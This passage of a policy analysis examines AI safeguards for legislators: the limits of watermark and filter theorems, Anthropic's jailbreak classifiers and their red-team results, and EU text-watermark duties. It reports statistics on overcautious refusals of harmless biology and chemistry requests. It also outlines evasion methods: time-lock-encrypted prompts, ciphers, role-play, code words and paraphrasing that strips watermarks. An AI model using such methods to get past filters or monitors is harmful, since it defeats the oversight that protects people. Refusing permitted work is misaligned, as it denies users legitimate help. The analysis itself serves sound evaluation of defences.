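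Detection also depends on the amount of text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), by Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, proves that detection is possible for any distance above zero if the detector can examine enough samples from the same source. By a standard inequality, a TV of 0.2 for single texts rises above 0.95 for a collection of 150 independent ones. A platform with hundreds of posts from an account might therefore succeed where a teacher with one essay cannot, though posts by one account are rarely independent. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) presents both results, which are compatible because the distance for a single text can stay small while the distance for a collection grows.

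The bound is a serious objection to a rule that would make schools or platforms identify unmarked AI writing one text at a time. It is a poor objection to a rule requiring AI text to be marked, because a watermark deliberately makes machine text different from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that the bound for watermarked text can be close to one. Paraphrasing can narrow the difference, and in their tests it cut detection of one watermark from 99.3% to 9.7%, but that is an experimental result and does not follow from the bound.

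### Theorems with narrower guarantees

Other theorems prove that certain watermarks are possible. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) defines a watermark as undetectable if no efficient observer can tell the marked model from the unmarked one with more than a negligible advantage. It proves that such watermarks exist under certain conditions, provided that a problem called sparse LPN is hard. (LPN, learning parity with noise, asks for hidden values given many equations, some of them wrong. In the sparse version each equation involves only a few of the values.)

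The undetectability result answers the claim that any watermark must make text noticeably worse, because an efficient test that noticed the damage would also reveal the watermark. It does not show that the watermark survives editing. The word "undetectable" can also confuse people, since the EU requires marks to be detectable. Delbianco and colleagues explain that it refers to observers without the key, and that an authorised detector can still recover the signal.

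Separate guarantees cover specified kinds of edits, and Delbianco and colleagues cite *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), by Golowich and Moitra, among the works that provide them. Zhang and colleagues attacked an older scheme of this type, Unigram, whose designers had proved that it withstands a limited number of edits. The attack lowered its average score from 8.2 to 1.5, below the usual threshold of about 1.6. This result contradicts neither theorem, because a long random walk can change far more words than Unigram's guarantee covers. A bill's sponsor who cites a "provably robust" watermark should therefore state how many edits, and of what kind, the proof allows.

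### Filters that cannot catch every harmful request

AI companies often screen requests to a model and its answers with a filter, a separate program that needs less computing power than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter can tell harmful requests from innocent ones. Its main theorem assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and that time-lock puzzles exist.

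A time-lock puzzle is quick to set and slow to solve. A small example is to start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. Anyone who doesn't know that 77 is 7 × 11 has to do the squarings one after another. The setter can use the factors to take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. With numbers hundreds of digits long and billions of squarings, the setter still finishes almost at once, and, if the assumption behind the puzzle is right, even a huge number of parallel computers would not help anyone else.

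The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the answer to such a puzzle. A language model that writes innocent prompts picks its words using random numbers, and the attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request. A fast filter cannot distinguish the resulting prompt from an ordinary one. The target model recovers the numbers from the words, takes the time to solve the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter that ran as long as the model could also decrypt the request, but Ball and colleagues argue that such a filter would be pointless, because a company could use it in place of the model and it would itself need to be made safe.

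The theorem concerns a model that the researchers designed to decode and obey enciphered requests. They concede that its behaviour may be "contrived", but cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), which exploited a flaw that had looked theoretical. The theft is a good reason to test whether deployed models will decode and obey such requests, but it does not prove that filters fail for models that won't.

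Ball and colleagues' result on filtering answers is even further from ordinary use. It concerns a harmful message hidden in the answer behind a puzzle that takes vastly longer to solve than the answer took to write, though a hypothetical judge of harm can read the message. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous because a person can read and follow them, so a filter usually has something to recognise. Ball and colleagues accept that filtering is trivial where harm is easy to recognise, and they aim their theorem at subtler cases, such as a business plan that covertly excludes certain customers.

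They nevertheless conclude in their abstract that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals". This follows from the theorems if "safety" means a guarantee that covers every possible model, but not if it means reducing harm from the models that companies sell. A legislator who reads only the abstract could easily take it in the second sense. A company could satisfy SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, or SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, with a filter that some attackers defeat.

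In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. The theorems rule out a checker that gives a correct answer for every possible program, but they allow one that may answer "unsure", and engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs. So an opponent of a testing duty can't use the theorems alone to show that nobody can verify the behaviour of an AI system.

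Undecidability theorems do not apply to a language model with fixed limits on the length of its input and output, because it has only finitely many possible exchanges. Checking all of them is still impossible in practice, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens. That is a strong argument against promising exhaustive tests, but it rests on the number of cases, not on undecidability. Undecidability becomes relevant again when a model can write and run programs without limits on time or memory, and a rule can require such limits.

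### When the rule does demand the impossible

Supporters of a rule can make the opposite mistake of dismissing a theorem as academic when the bill demands exactly what the theorem rules out. The table's middle column lists hypothetical duties that each result would rule out if its assumptions hold, and the right-hand column lists duties that it would not.

| Result | Defeats a duty to | Does not defeat a duty to |
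|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues on removing watermarks | Ensure that no user can remove the mark without spoiling the text | Mark text as it leaves the model, with a mark that survives a listed set of edits |
| Sadasivan and colleagues on detection | Identify any single AI text, even if it is unmarked and imitates a person closely | Mark text at the source |
| Ball and colleagues on filters | Guarantee, for any model at all, that a fast outside filter blocks every harmful request | Filter requests, measure how many attacks succeed and repair what testers find |
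| Turing and Rice on undecidability | Classify every possible program correctly as safe or unsafe | Run only programs that a checker can verify |

Suppose a sponsor defends the first duty in the middle column by showing that a watermark survived ten paraphrasing tools. Even an excellent demonstration would not answer the objection, because the bill also promises protection against tools that were not tested. The sponsor could cite Harel-Canada and colleagues, who conclude that watermarking is far more robust than theoretical models suggest. But their evidence covers three watermarks and one family of attacks, and they warn that better automated judges of quality might make the attacks viable.

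Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. Suppose a prompt has a thousand good answers, and the user also asks for an answer that meets an arbitrary numerical condition which about one text in a thousand satisfies. Roughly one good answer remains, so the model can't vary its answer to embed a watermark. They noted in 2023 that models could not yet follow such instructions, but a permanent legal duty should not depend on that limitation lasting.

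Whether a research programme is realistic can depend on what "robust" means. Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, compared existing methods with the AI Act's four criteria, found that none "yet" satisfies all of them, and recommended more research on marks built into a model's architecture. The "yet" is reasonable if a robust watermark only has to survive a defined list of changes. If it has to survive anyone's attempt to remove it, more research will help only if it produces a watermark for which the assumptions of Zhang and colleagues fail.

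The EU duty avoids the theorem largely because of its qualifications. A legislature that copied Article 50 without the words about technical feasibility would replace a duty that companies can attempt with one that may be impossible under the theorem. A sponsor who wants firmer wording can instead specify the text length, the permitted error rates and the edits that the mark must survive. The EU's code of practice goes part of the way by asking signatories to test their marks against paraphrasing, translation and deliberate attacks, but it does not require the marks to survive them all. Delbianco and colleagues warn regulators against reading the marking duty as an implied warranty that detection will work, especially for short texts.

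## Judging whether a laboratory result will hold in deployment

If no theorem rules a measure out, researchers can try to build it. Their first success is usually a proof of concept, in which they choose the inputs, the length of the test and often the attackers. A legislator needs to know whether the method will still work when a company runs it for millions of customers, some of whom want to break it. The table lists what to check. An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works.

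| What to check | Evidence to ask for | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attackers | Results from skilled people who knew the design, had a reason to break it and could try again, with the hours they spent | The tests used only old attacks, or new ones succeed soon after launch |
| Scale | A trial on real traffic, including very long conversations | The firm screens only a sample, or checks answers after users have received them |
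| Running cost | Added computing for a named model, plus the wages of people who review flags | The firm saves money by screening less |
| False positives on ordinary users | Wrongly refused requests, overall and among people who work near the forbidden subject | Doctors, teachers or researchers complain or leave |
| Languages and products | Catch rates and error rates for each language and each route to the model | An attack that fails in English works in another language, or one route has no safeguard |
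| Upkeep | Dated retests after every change of model or rules | Performance slips after a release and users notice first |
| Independent replication | Results from a group that the developer neither pays nor selects | Other teams get worse results, or nobody has tried |

Many safeguards fail at the first row. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues found that many published defences for language models failed under stronger testing.

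### Technology readiness levels

Engineers use technology readiness levels to rate how far a technology has progressed from the laboratory to the field. NASA began developing the scale in the 1970s, and the European Union uses it to describe the research it funds. Level 1 means that scientists have observed the basic principle. Level 3 is a proof of concept, level 4 a test in the laboratory, level 6 a demonstration in a realistic environment and level 9 a system proven in actual use. A legislator can use the scale to question a developer's claim that a technology is "proven", which is an exaggeration if the result is only at level 4.

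The technology readiness scale suits spacecraft better than AI safeguards because attackers study a safeguard and adapt to it, whereas radiation does not adapt to a spacecraft's shielding. A safeguard can therefore reach level 9 and later stop working even though nobody has altered it. The levels also leave out cost and false alarms, so a filter that blocked half of a company's customers could be at level 9 if the company kept running it. For software that people try to defeat, the date of the last serious attempt to break it is at least as informative as its level.

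### From prototype to product: Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has taken one safeguard against jailbreaks from prototype to commercial use. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The greatest worry is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a subject, because a novice building a weapon would need many reliable answers.

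In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not discuss. A recipe for mustard is allowed, for example, but one for mustard gas is not. A language model then wrote thousands of harmless and harmful examples, which the researchers translated, paraphrased and rewrote in the style of known jailbreaks. They used the results to train two classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer token by token and can stop it partway.

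The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to break it, told them how it worked and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that answered ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours, though the uncertainty is large enough that the paper claims only "over 3,000". Nobody got all ten answers from one jailbreak, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed until the researchers found a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Because the error was in the system around the classifier, a test has to cover both.

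This robust prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. Smaller classifiers were later trained on many more harmless examples and covered only chemical weapons. Against 10,000 machine-written attacks, they reduced the success rate from 86% without classifiers to 4.4%. They increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

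In February 2025 Anthropic opened a model guarded by classifiers to the public for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for the first five days, but over the last two, four people got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal. The successful tricks included ciphers, role-play and replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water". The demo was easier to break than a live service in two ways that Anthropic points out. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real criminal could learn only by trying the instructions, and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the week.

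### The second generation

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, described two kinds of attack that got past the first generation. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden question through some computer code and asks the model to reassemble and answer it. In the other, the attacker sets up code words with the model, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looks innocent to a classifier that examines the answer without the question. These disguises also impair the model's performance. When Claude Opus 4 worked through two attacks of this general type, its score on a test of advanced science fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. But the wide gap between the two suggests that a better disguise might impair the model much less.

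They switched to a classifier that reads the answer together with the question, which used 50% more compute than the old pair. They offset the increase with a cascade, in which a light first check covers all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second check that needs more compute. The first check in the final system is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing, so it adds almost no compute. The theorem of Ball and colleagues does not cover the probe, because it concerns separate filters much faster than the model, and the probe works from inside the model.

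| Version | Testing | Attacks that succeeded | Refusals on ordinary traffic | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | About 4,720 hours by people | No universal jailbreak | About 44% of traffic | High |
| Improved version, 2025, chemical weapons only | 10,000 machine-written attacks | 4.4%, against 86% without classifiers | 0.38 points more | 23.7% |
| Second generation, 2026 | About 1,736 hours by people | One high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak | 0.05% | About 1% |

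The last row comes from 198,000 attempts and a month in which the system screened real traffic. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets at least half the detail an unguarded model would give on more than five of eight questions. The first generation had shown 13 of these in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the testers would have expected three or four in 198,000 attempts and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The improvement is probably real, but a single discovery is weak evidence of its size.

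The result also depends on who attacks the system. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts on an earlier cascade, which lacked the probe, and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A legislator who asked only for the bounty result would have missed this more important finding, even though the answer was accurate.

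### What cheaper screening gives up

A filter's cost depends heavily on the model it uses. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested language models as screens for attacks on websites, which is a different task from guarding a chatbot, but the costs are calculated in a similar way. For a service with ten million short requests a day, one model would cost about $93,000 a year and another $614,000. Longer requests cost proportionately more.

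Cascades cut such bills, but the expensive classifier cannot catch attacks that the cheap one fails to pass on. The same paper placed several cheap screens in front of the $93,000 model and left one type of attack out of the screens' training. The model caught 99% of those attacks alone, but only 19% behind a screen that counted short runs of characters. The rate was 79% with a small language model as the screen and 97% with a set of rules that needed no attack examples, though the rules let through 71% of attacks that got around a login. A developer who reports a cascade's savings should therefore also report the whole chain's catch rate on types of attack left out of the first stage's training.

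OpenAI uses small classifiers to decide which conversations its slower and more careful model assesses, according to *Exstill* (2026), and sometimes runs that model separately from the answer so that users do not have to wait. Running it separately is reasonable for finding abusive accounts but gives weaker protection where one answer could do serious harm, so a bill that requires "screening" should specify whether the check must finish before the user sees the text. Other types of check may also need more computing power. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI monitors its GPT-6 Astra model for signs of misaligned behaviour whenever customers let it use tools, and that OpenAI describes the computing power this takes as significant.

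### False alarms at ten million requests a day

Suppose a company applies a detector with a 1% false positive rate to 10 million ordinary requests a day. It will wrongly flag 100,000 of them. If another 100 requests each day are dangerous and the detector catches 95, fewer than one in a thousand of its flags will be correct. If a reviewer needs two minutes per flag, the company will need more than 400 full-time reviewers to check them all.

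How far a flag can be trusted depends on the base rate, the share of requests that are dangerous to begin with, which is presumably tiny for weapons questions. People often take a 1% false positive rate to mean that 99% of flags are right, but the two would be close only if dangerous requests were about as common as harmless ones. At the second generation's false positive rate of 0.05%, the same company, with 10 million requests a day, would refuse 5,000 harmless ones, and about one flag in 54 would be correct. The cascade helps because a flag from the probe only triggers a closer look. In Anthropic's trial the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, which for this company would be 550,000 requests a day, and nearly all of those users would notice nothing.

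A low average rate of false alarms can still place a heavy burden on a few people. If biologists send 0.1% of all requests and receive every false alarm, an overall rate of 0.05% means that the system refuses half of their requests. Sharma and colleagues found the rise in refusals more noticeable for questions about chemistry. *BioFirewall* (2026), which tested Claude models on screening biological sequences, found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6%. Those refusals may have come from the models themselves and not from classifiers, but the effect on a biologist would be the same.

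When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it sent requests flagged by its filters to a weaker model instead of refusing them. ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic had predicted this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Users soon complained of false alarms, among them an immunologist who had used standard cancer terminology, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the filters. The 5% prediction is not directly comparable with January's 0.05%, because Fable's filters covered hacking as well as biology and chemistry, and because the prediction counts sessions, which contain many requests, while the January figure counts requests. Even so, the January figure would have been a poor guide to how often Fable's filters interrupted users.

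### Coverage and upkeep

A safeguard protects only the platforms on which it runs. Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records that would have revealed the gap. When Anthropic later searched the conversations, it found 1,197 high-risk transcripts and traced all but 62 to its own staff or to deliberate testing.

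Red-teaming could not have found a route to the model where the classifier was off, because the testers attacked a system with it switched on. Useful evidence would be a list of every route to the model, including those customers never see, and the results of regularly sending a harmless test request through each one to check whether the classifier responds. This safeguard can't protect open-weight models, since anyone can run them without the classifier.

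Sharma and colleagues translated training examples between languages, which is sensible preparation, but only separate results for each language would show whether it worked. The classifiers may miss a harmful request in Swahili or Tamil, or flag an innocent one. Sharma and colleagues also caution that they tested a chatbot with preset questions, which leaves open how well the classifiers would work in other products.

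Classifiers need continual upkeep because the model, the rules and the attackers all change. A probe depends on the internal numbers of one model, so Anthropic has to train a new one for each model it guards. Within two months of Fable's release, Anthropic had rewritten the rules of its biology classifier, consulted experts and updated the training data, according to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the changes cut blocks in biology by about 85%, while requests about virology and toxicology still went to the weaker model. The model had earlier been withdrawn temporarily after Amazon found a way around its protections against hacking. Estimates of a classifier's cost should include this upkeep as well as the percentage of computing it uses.

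In May 2026 the classifiers flagged a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The request came from someone connected with a military research institute. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) adds that after Claude refused, the user turned to VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach less restricted models. This one case cannot give a success rate, because nobody knows how many similar requests went unnoticed.

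### What others have replicated

Most of the evidence that Anthropic's classifiers work comes from Anthropic. Outsiders attacked the classifiers, but the company chose the questions, graded the answers and wrote the papers. It thanks British and American government institutes for testing various versions, which is encouraging, but the acknowledgement doesn't include their results.

The cost savings are easier to believe because another company found something similar. *Exstill* reports that Google DeepMind's probe passes about 8% of traffic to a larger model and outperforms that model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The hardest part was moving from short inputs to long ones, a problem that a laboratory test on short prompts would have missed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several other groups that have used probes as a first line of defence. None of this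 work confirms the claim that Anthropic's own system resists attack. Sharma and colleagues withheld some details for security, so an outside laboratory cannot rebuild the system and would need access to the real one to test it.

### How true numbers mislead

The abstract of the 2025 paper reports results from two different versions of the system. Over 3,000 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak against a prototype that refused 44% of traffic. The classifiers added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals in a later version, which bounty hunters had not attacked when the paper appeared. The abstract distinguishes the "early" system from the "enhanced" classifiers, but that distinction is easily lost if a lobbyist quotes both figures together at a hearing.

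The 0.38% also covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the wider set of weapons in the original test, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is the relevant figure for a bill covering all those weapons. Anthropic says the 0.38% rise was not statistically significant, meaning that a sample of 5,000 conversations was too small to distinguish 19 more refusals from chance. A legislator might misread this as "no effect", but at 10 million conversations a day, a 0.38% rise would be 38,000 more refusals.

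Comparisons can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues' table comparing the two generations lists the older system at 0.073% on production traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Neither figure is wrong, because the versions and thresholds differed. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.036% and a 5.4-fold reduction in compute, while the longer paper leads with 0.05% and a 40-fold reduction. The abstract's figures describe the cascade without the probe, so quoting its refusal rate alongside the 40-fold reduction would combine results from two different systems.

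A finding that compliance is inexpensive can mislead even when it comes from a single system. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, built software that checks AI systems against the EU AI Act. On one company's advisory chatbot, it reproduced all eight findings of a 72-hour manual audit in 18 hours. This is weak support for a bill's sponsor to claim that audits can be 75% cheaper, because the saving comes from one chatbot and 14 of the 18 hours were still human work. A firm starting from nothing would also have to choose its thresholds and connect the checks to its own systems. Comparing the software with the manual audit cannot reveal problems that both missed. Paul and Nandy warn of "misplaced confidence", because a pass certifies only the criteria written into the software.

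## Testing a measure in use: text watermarks and the EU marking duty

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each put a text watermark into a product that the public uses, so anyone judging the claim that the EU's marking duty is unworkable can look at working systems as well as prototypes. Most of the figures come from the companies, but a competitor and some academics have now examined parts of the evidence.

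### How the mark gets into the text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", after which "grey" and "overcast" are both likely and "sugary" is not. The best-known watermarks keep these probabilities and change the source of the randomness.

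The company creates a secret key. At each position, a hash function scrambles the key together with the last few tokens to give every candidate token a number. Anyone who has the key and the text can recalculate these numbers, which look random to everyone else. The model then tends to pick likely tokens that have high numbers. Since the numbers depend on the preceding words, the model may pick "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in the next.

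Google's SynthID-Text chooses each word by tournament. In the simplest version, the program draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities, the key gives each a score of 0 or 1, and the one with the higher score wins. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50%. Half the time both draws produce the same word, which scores 1 with a probability of 50%. The other half of the time the words differ, and the winner scores 1 unless both scored 0, which gives 75%. Overall the chosen word scores 1 in 62.5% of cases, against 50% in unmarked text, a bias of 12.5 percentage points. If one word has a probability of 95%, the two draws are usually the same and the bias shrinks to about 2.4 points. Where only one token is right, the bias is zero, so sums, names and most computer code carry little of the mark.

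The detector checks a text by recalculating the scores and adding them up. A 400-token text written without the key would score about 200, with a standard deviation of 10. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag any score above about 223. If the average bias were 9.5 points, marked texts would score 238 on average, and the detector would catch more than 90% of them. Commercial versions run several rounds of the tournament for each token to collect more evidence from each choice.

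Each token's probability, averaged over all possible keys, equals the one the model gave it. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, contrasts such "distortion-free" designs with an older kind that raises the probability of a secret list of tokens, which makes the mark easier to detect but lowers the quality of the text. But if the key of a distortion-free design fully determines every choice, the same question always gets the same answer. Designers therefore leave some of the randomness outside the key, which makes answers more varied and the mark weaker. OpenAI's textGrain does this explicitly, by letting the key account for only a set fraction of the entropy (the amount of uncertainty) in each choice.

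### Google's trial and OpenAI's delay

In 2024, Google DeepMind published in *Nature* the first large demonstration of a text watermark, SynthID-Text, in a live product. The test covered about 20 million Gemini responses. Google compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of marked and unmarked answers and found no statistically significant drop in user feedback. In a separate study, people who read the two side by side saw no difference in quality.

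These ratings are strong evidence against the claim that a watermark must make answers noticeably worse. They are weaker evidence about unusual tasks, because a fault that affected only contract drafting, for instance, would barely affect an average over millions of ordinary chats. They also don't show whether the watermark survives the changes people make to a text after copying it. Google has since released SynthID-Text as open source, so other developers can use it instead of inventing their own method.

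OpenAI had its own watermarking system at the time but did not release it. Tweakers' *OpenAI heeft tool om AI-teksten van watermerk te voorzien*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system had been ready for a year and that the company had debated its release for two. Besides the worries about circumvention, stigma and false alarms described earlier, there was a survey by OpenAI in which about a third of the ChatGPT users asked preferred that the tool never be released. According to Digital Trends, the company had also withdrawn an earlier detector, released in January 2023, because it caught too little AI text and too often flagged people's own writing as AI-generated.

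The 2023 tool guessed from the style of the writing. Detectors of that kind have made far more mistakes with non-native English writers, as Delbianco and colleagues note, whereas a watermark detector looks for a key and avoids some of this bias. OpenAI's worry in 2024 was different, because even a perfectly accurate detector would expose people who rely on AI to write in a second language, and better technology would expose them more reliably. That concern was a reason to think about how schools and employers would use a detector, not evidence that the watermark was hard to build.

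### What Article 50(2) and the Code require

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way that allows detection. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art. The duty doesn't apply to AI that only assists with standard editing and doesn't change the substance of the user's text, or to systems legally authorised for investigating crime.

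The Commission's Code of Practice, finalised on 10 June 2026, turns this duty into commitments for companies that sign it. They normally apply two layers of marking: digitally signed metadata, which is a record attached to a file that names its origin, and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Plain text loses its metadata when copied, so one layer is enough for free-form text, and the Code calls for a watermark in texts longer than 200 tokens.

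Signatories must also offer a way to detect their marks. They may restrict access to a text detector if its results could mislead people, but only until detection becomes reliable enough, and verified experts with a legitimate need must still be able to use it. Watermark detectors must be interoperable by 2 February 2027, and users must be able to download a signed copy of a result.

Delbianco and colleagues disagree with the law firm Wilson Sonsini about the Code's legal effect, arguing that signing is neither conclusive evidence of compliance nor enough to create a formal presumption of it. Companies still face considerable practical pressure to sign, because one that chooses another method has to document why that method satisfies the Act, may have to compare it point by point with the Code, and can expect more questions from the authorities.

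### Two ways to deploy

Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026 that its future Claude models would mark their text, using a version of SynthID-Text. It is applying the mark worldwide because it does not "yet have a durable way to scope it by region". It planned to add the mark to its older models, which have a deadline of 2 December 2026, in the months after the announcement. OpenAI announced textGrain on 5 October for eligible EU users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, on every plan. Outside developers can turn textGrain on, but it is off by default.

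OpenAI evidently found a way to limit a watermark by region, at least for its own customers, so the difficulty Anthropic describes is not a general obstacle. But with a regional watermark, a user in Brazil can generate an unmarked article and publish it in Lisbon. Worldwide marking prevents this, though it also marks the text of people whose legislatures have not required it.

Anthropic adopted a rival's published technique, which is evidence that the technique does not depend on its inventor's private knowledge. Both firms run their own models, however, so neither case shows whether a company that builds on a supplier's model could do the same.

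### How often detectors find the mark

In its technical report, OpenAI tested textGrain with a target false positive rate of 1%. Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil* and Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* give the same figure.

| Passage | Share detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited, on subjects such as psychology | About 80% |
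| 400 tokens, unedited, on subjects such as psychology | About 95% |
| 400 tokens, before synonym replacement | About 92% |
| 400 tokens, 10% of words replaced with synonyms | 66% |
| 400 tokens, 25% of words replaced with synonyms | 17% |

The Code's 200-token threshold therefore falls at a length where OpenAI's detector misses one marked passage in five, even in a subject that suits the method. Detection rates are much lower for mathematics and recipes, which leave the model little choice of words. Cybernews breaks the results down by length and subject but not by language. Figures for each language are also needed to assess a duty that covers the EU's 24 official languages, since a detector that works well in English may do much worse in Estonian or Maltese.

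The best outside check of textGrain comes from Meta, which has a watermark of its own and so had no reason to favor OpenAI's. Sander and colleagues at Meta built their own copy of textGrain and compared it with SynthID-Text on an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, which answered open-ended questions by explaining a topic in simple terms. Each method identified 89% of 200-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of OpenAI's target. This supports OpenAI's claim that textGrain at least matches SynthID-Text, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's 80% figure, because the model, questions and watermark strength were all different. OpenAI had not published its code, and Meta's copy may not match the settings OpenAI uses.

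Meta's tests also found a problem that an ordinary laboratory trial would miss. Companies can speed up a large model with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens at a time and the large model accepts or replaces them. The replacement tokens are hard to mark because the draft has already used up the keyed random numbers for that position. With speculative decoding on, detection of 200-token answers fell from 89% to 50% for SynthID-Text and to 67% for textGrain. OpenAI's own recipe for this situation reached 84%, but each round produced 5% fewer tokens, which lost part of the gain in speed. Meta's TextSeal2 reached 89% without that loss by reusing what was left of the random numbers from the draft. Meta designed TextSeal2 and adapted most of its rivals to the test, so someone else needs to confirm the ranking. The drop in detection is reason enough to ask any company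 that quotes a detection rate whether it measured the rate with its production speed-ups on.

Text that leaves few choices of wording remains hard for every method. On competition mathematics, with the speed-up on, the best watermark was detectable in 41% of answers after 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), and OpenAI's recipe in 38%. On short programming tasks, without the speed-up, the methods ranged from 39% to 59% at 256 tokens. Nobody has shown that any method could meet a rule requiring the same detection rate for all kinds of text.

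A company can also improve detection without changing the mark. Sander and colleagues gave more weight to tokens where the model had a real choice, which raised textGrain's detection rate for unedited 200-token answers to 97%. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that OpenAI's published test, which adds up the scores, misses marked texts more often than it needs to. They propose a different test that uses the same inputs and does better as texts get longer. Article 50(2) refers to the state of the art, so once a better detector is public and takes little compute to run, a company will find it harder to defend a worse one.

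The same paper finds a weakness in textGrain itself. Suppose a text has n tokens, editing leaves the mark in a share n^−p of them, and the model's uncertainty about each token is about n^−q. The older Gumbel-max watermark, in which the key settles every choice, stays detectable as long as 2p + q is below 1. For textGrain in its default form, p + q must be below ½, a stricter condition whenever q is above zero. With 10,000 tokens and q = 0.2, Gumbel-max could in principle be detected with about 2.5% of the marked tokens intact, while textGrain would need about 6.3%. These numbers are only illustrative, because the theorem describes what happens as texts grow without limit and ignores constant factors. In Meta's experiments with random word substitutions, textGrain held up as well as TextSeal2, a modified Gumbel-max.

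### How long a text has to be

Delbianco and colleagues supply a formula that a legislator's adviser can use with a pocket calculator. The number of tokens a detector needs is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4ε²(1 − δ)^(2(h + 1)))

Here ε is the bias, h is the number of preceding tokens that the hash function uses, and δ is the share of tokens replaced at random. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and depend on the permitted error rates. For 1% false positives and 95% detection they are 2.326 and 1.645, and the square of their sum is about 15.8.

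With a bias of 0.095 and no editing, the denominator is 4 × 0.095² = 0.0361, and the detector needs about 437 tokens, or roughly 330 English words. If an editor replaces one token in ten and the hash function uses the previous four tokens, a token's score keeps its bias only when that token and the four before it are all unchanged. The chance of this is 0.9^5, or 59%. The detector averages over all the scores because it cannot identify the unaffected ones, so the bias falls from 0.095 to 0.056. The required length is inversely proportional to the square of the bias, so it rises to about 1,250 tokens.

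If 59% of the scores survive, 740 tokens (437 divided by 0.59) are still not enough, because the detector cannot discard the spoiled scores. Assuming that it can is an easy mistake, and one that favours the company. In their simulations, Delbianco and colleagues found that this reasoning overstated the amount of editing a watermark can tolerate by a factor of nearly two.

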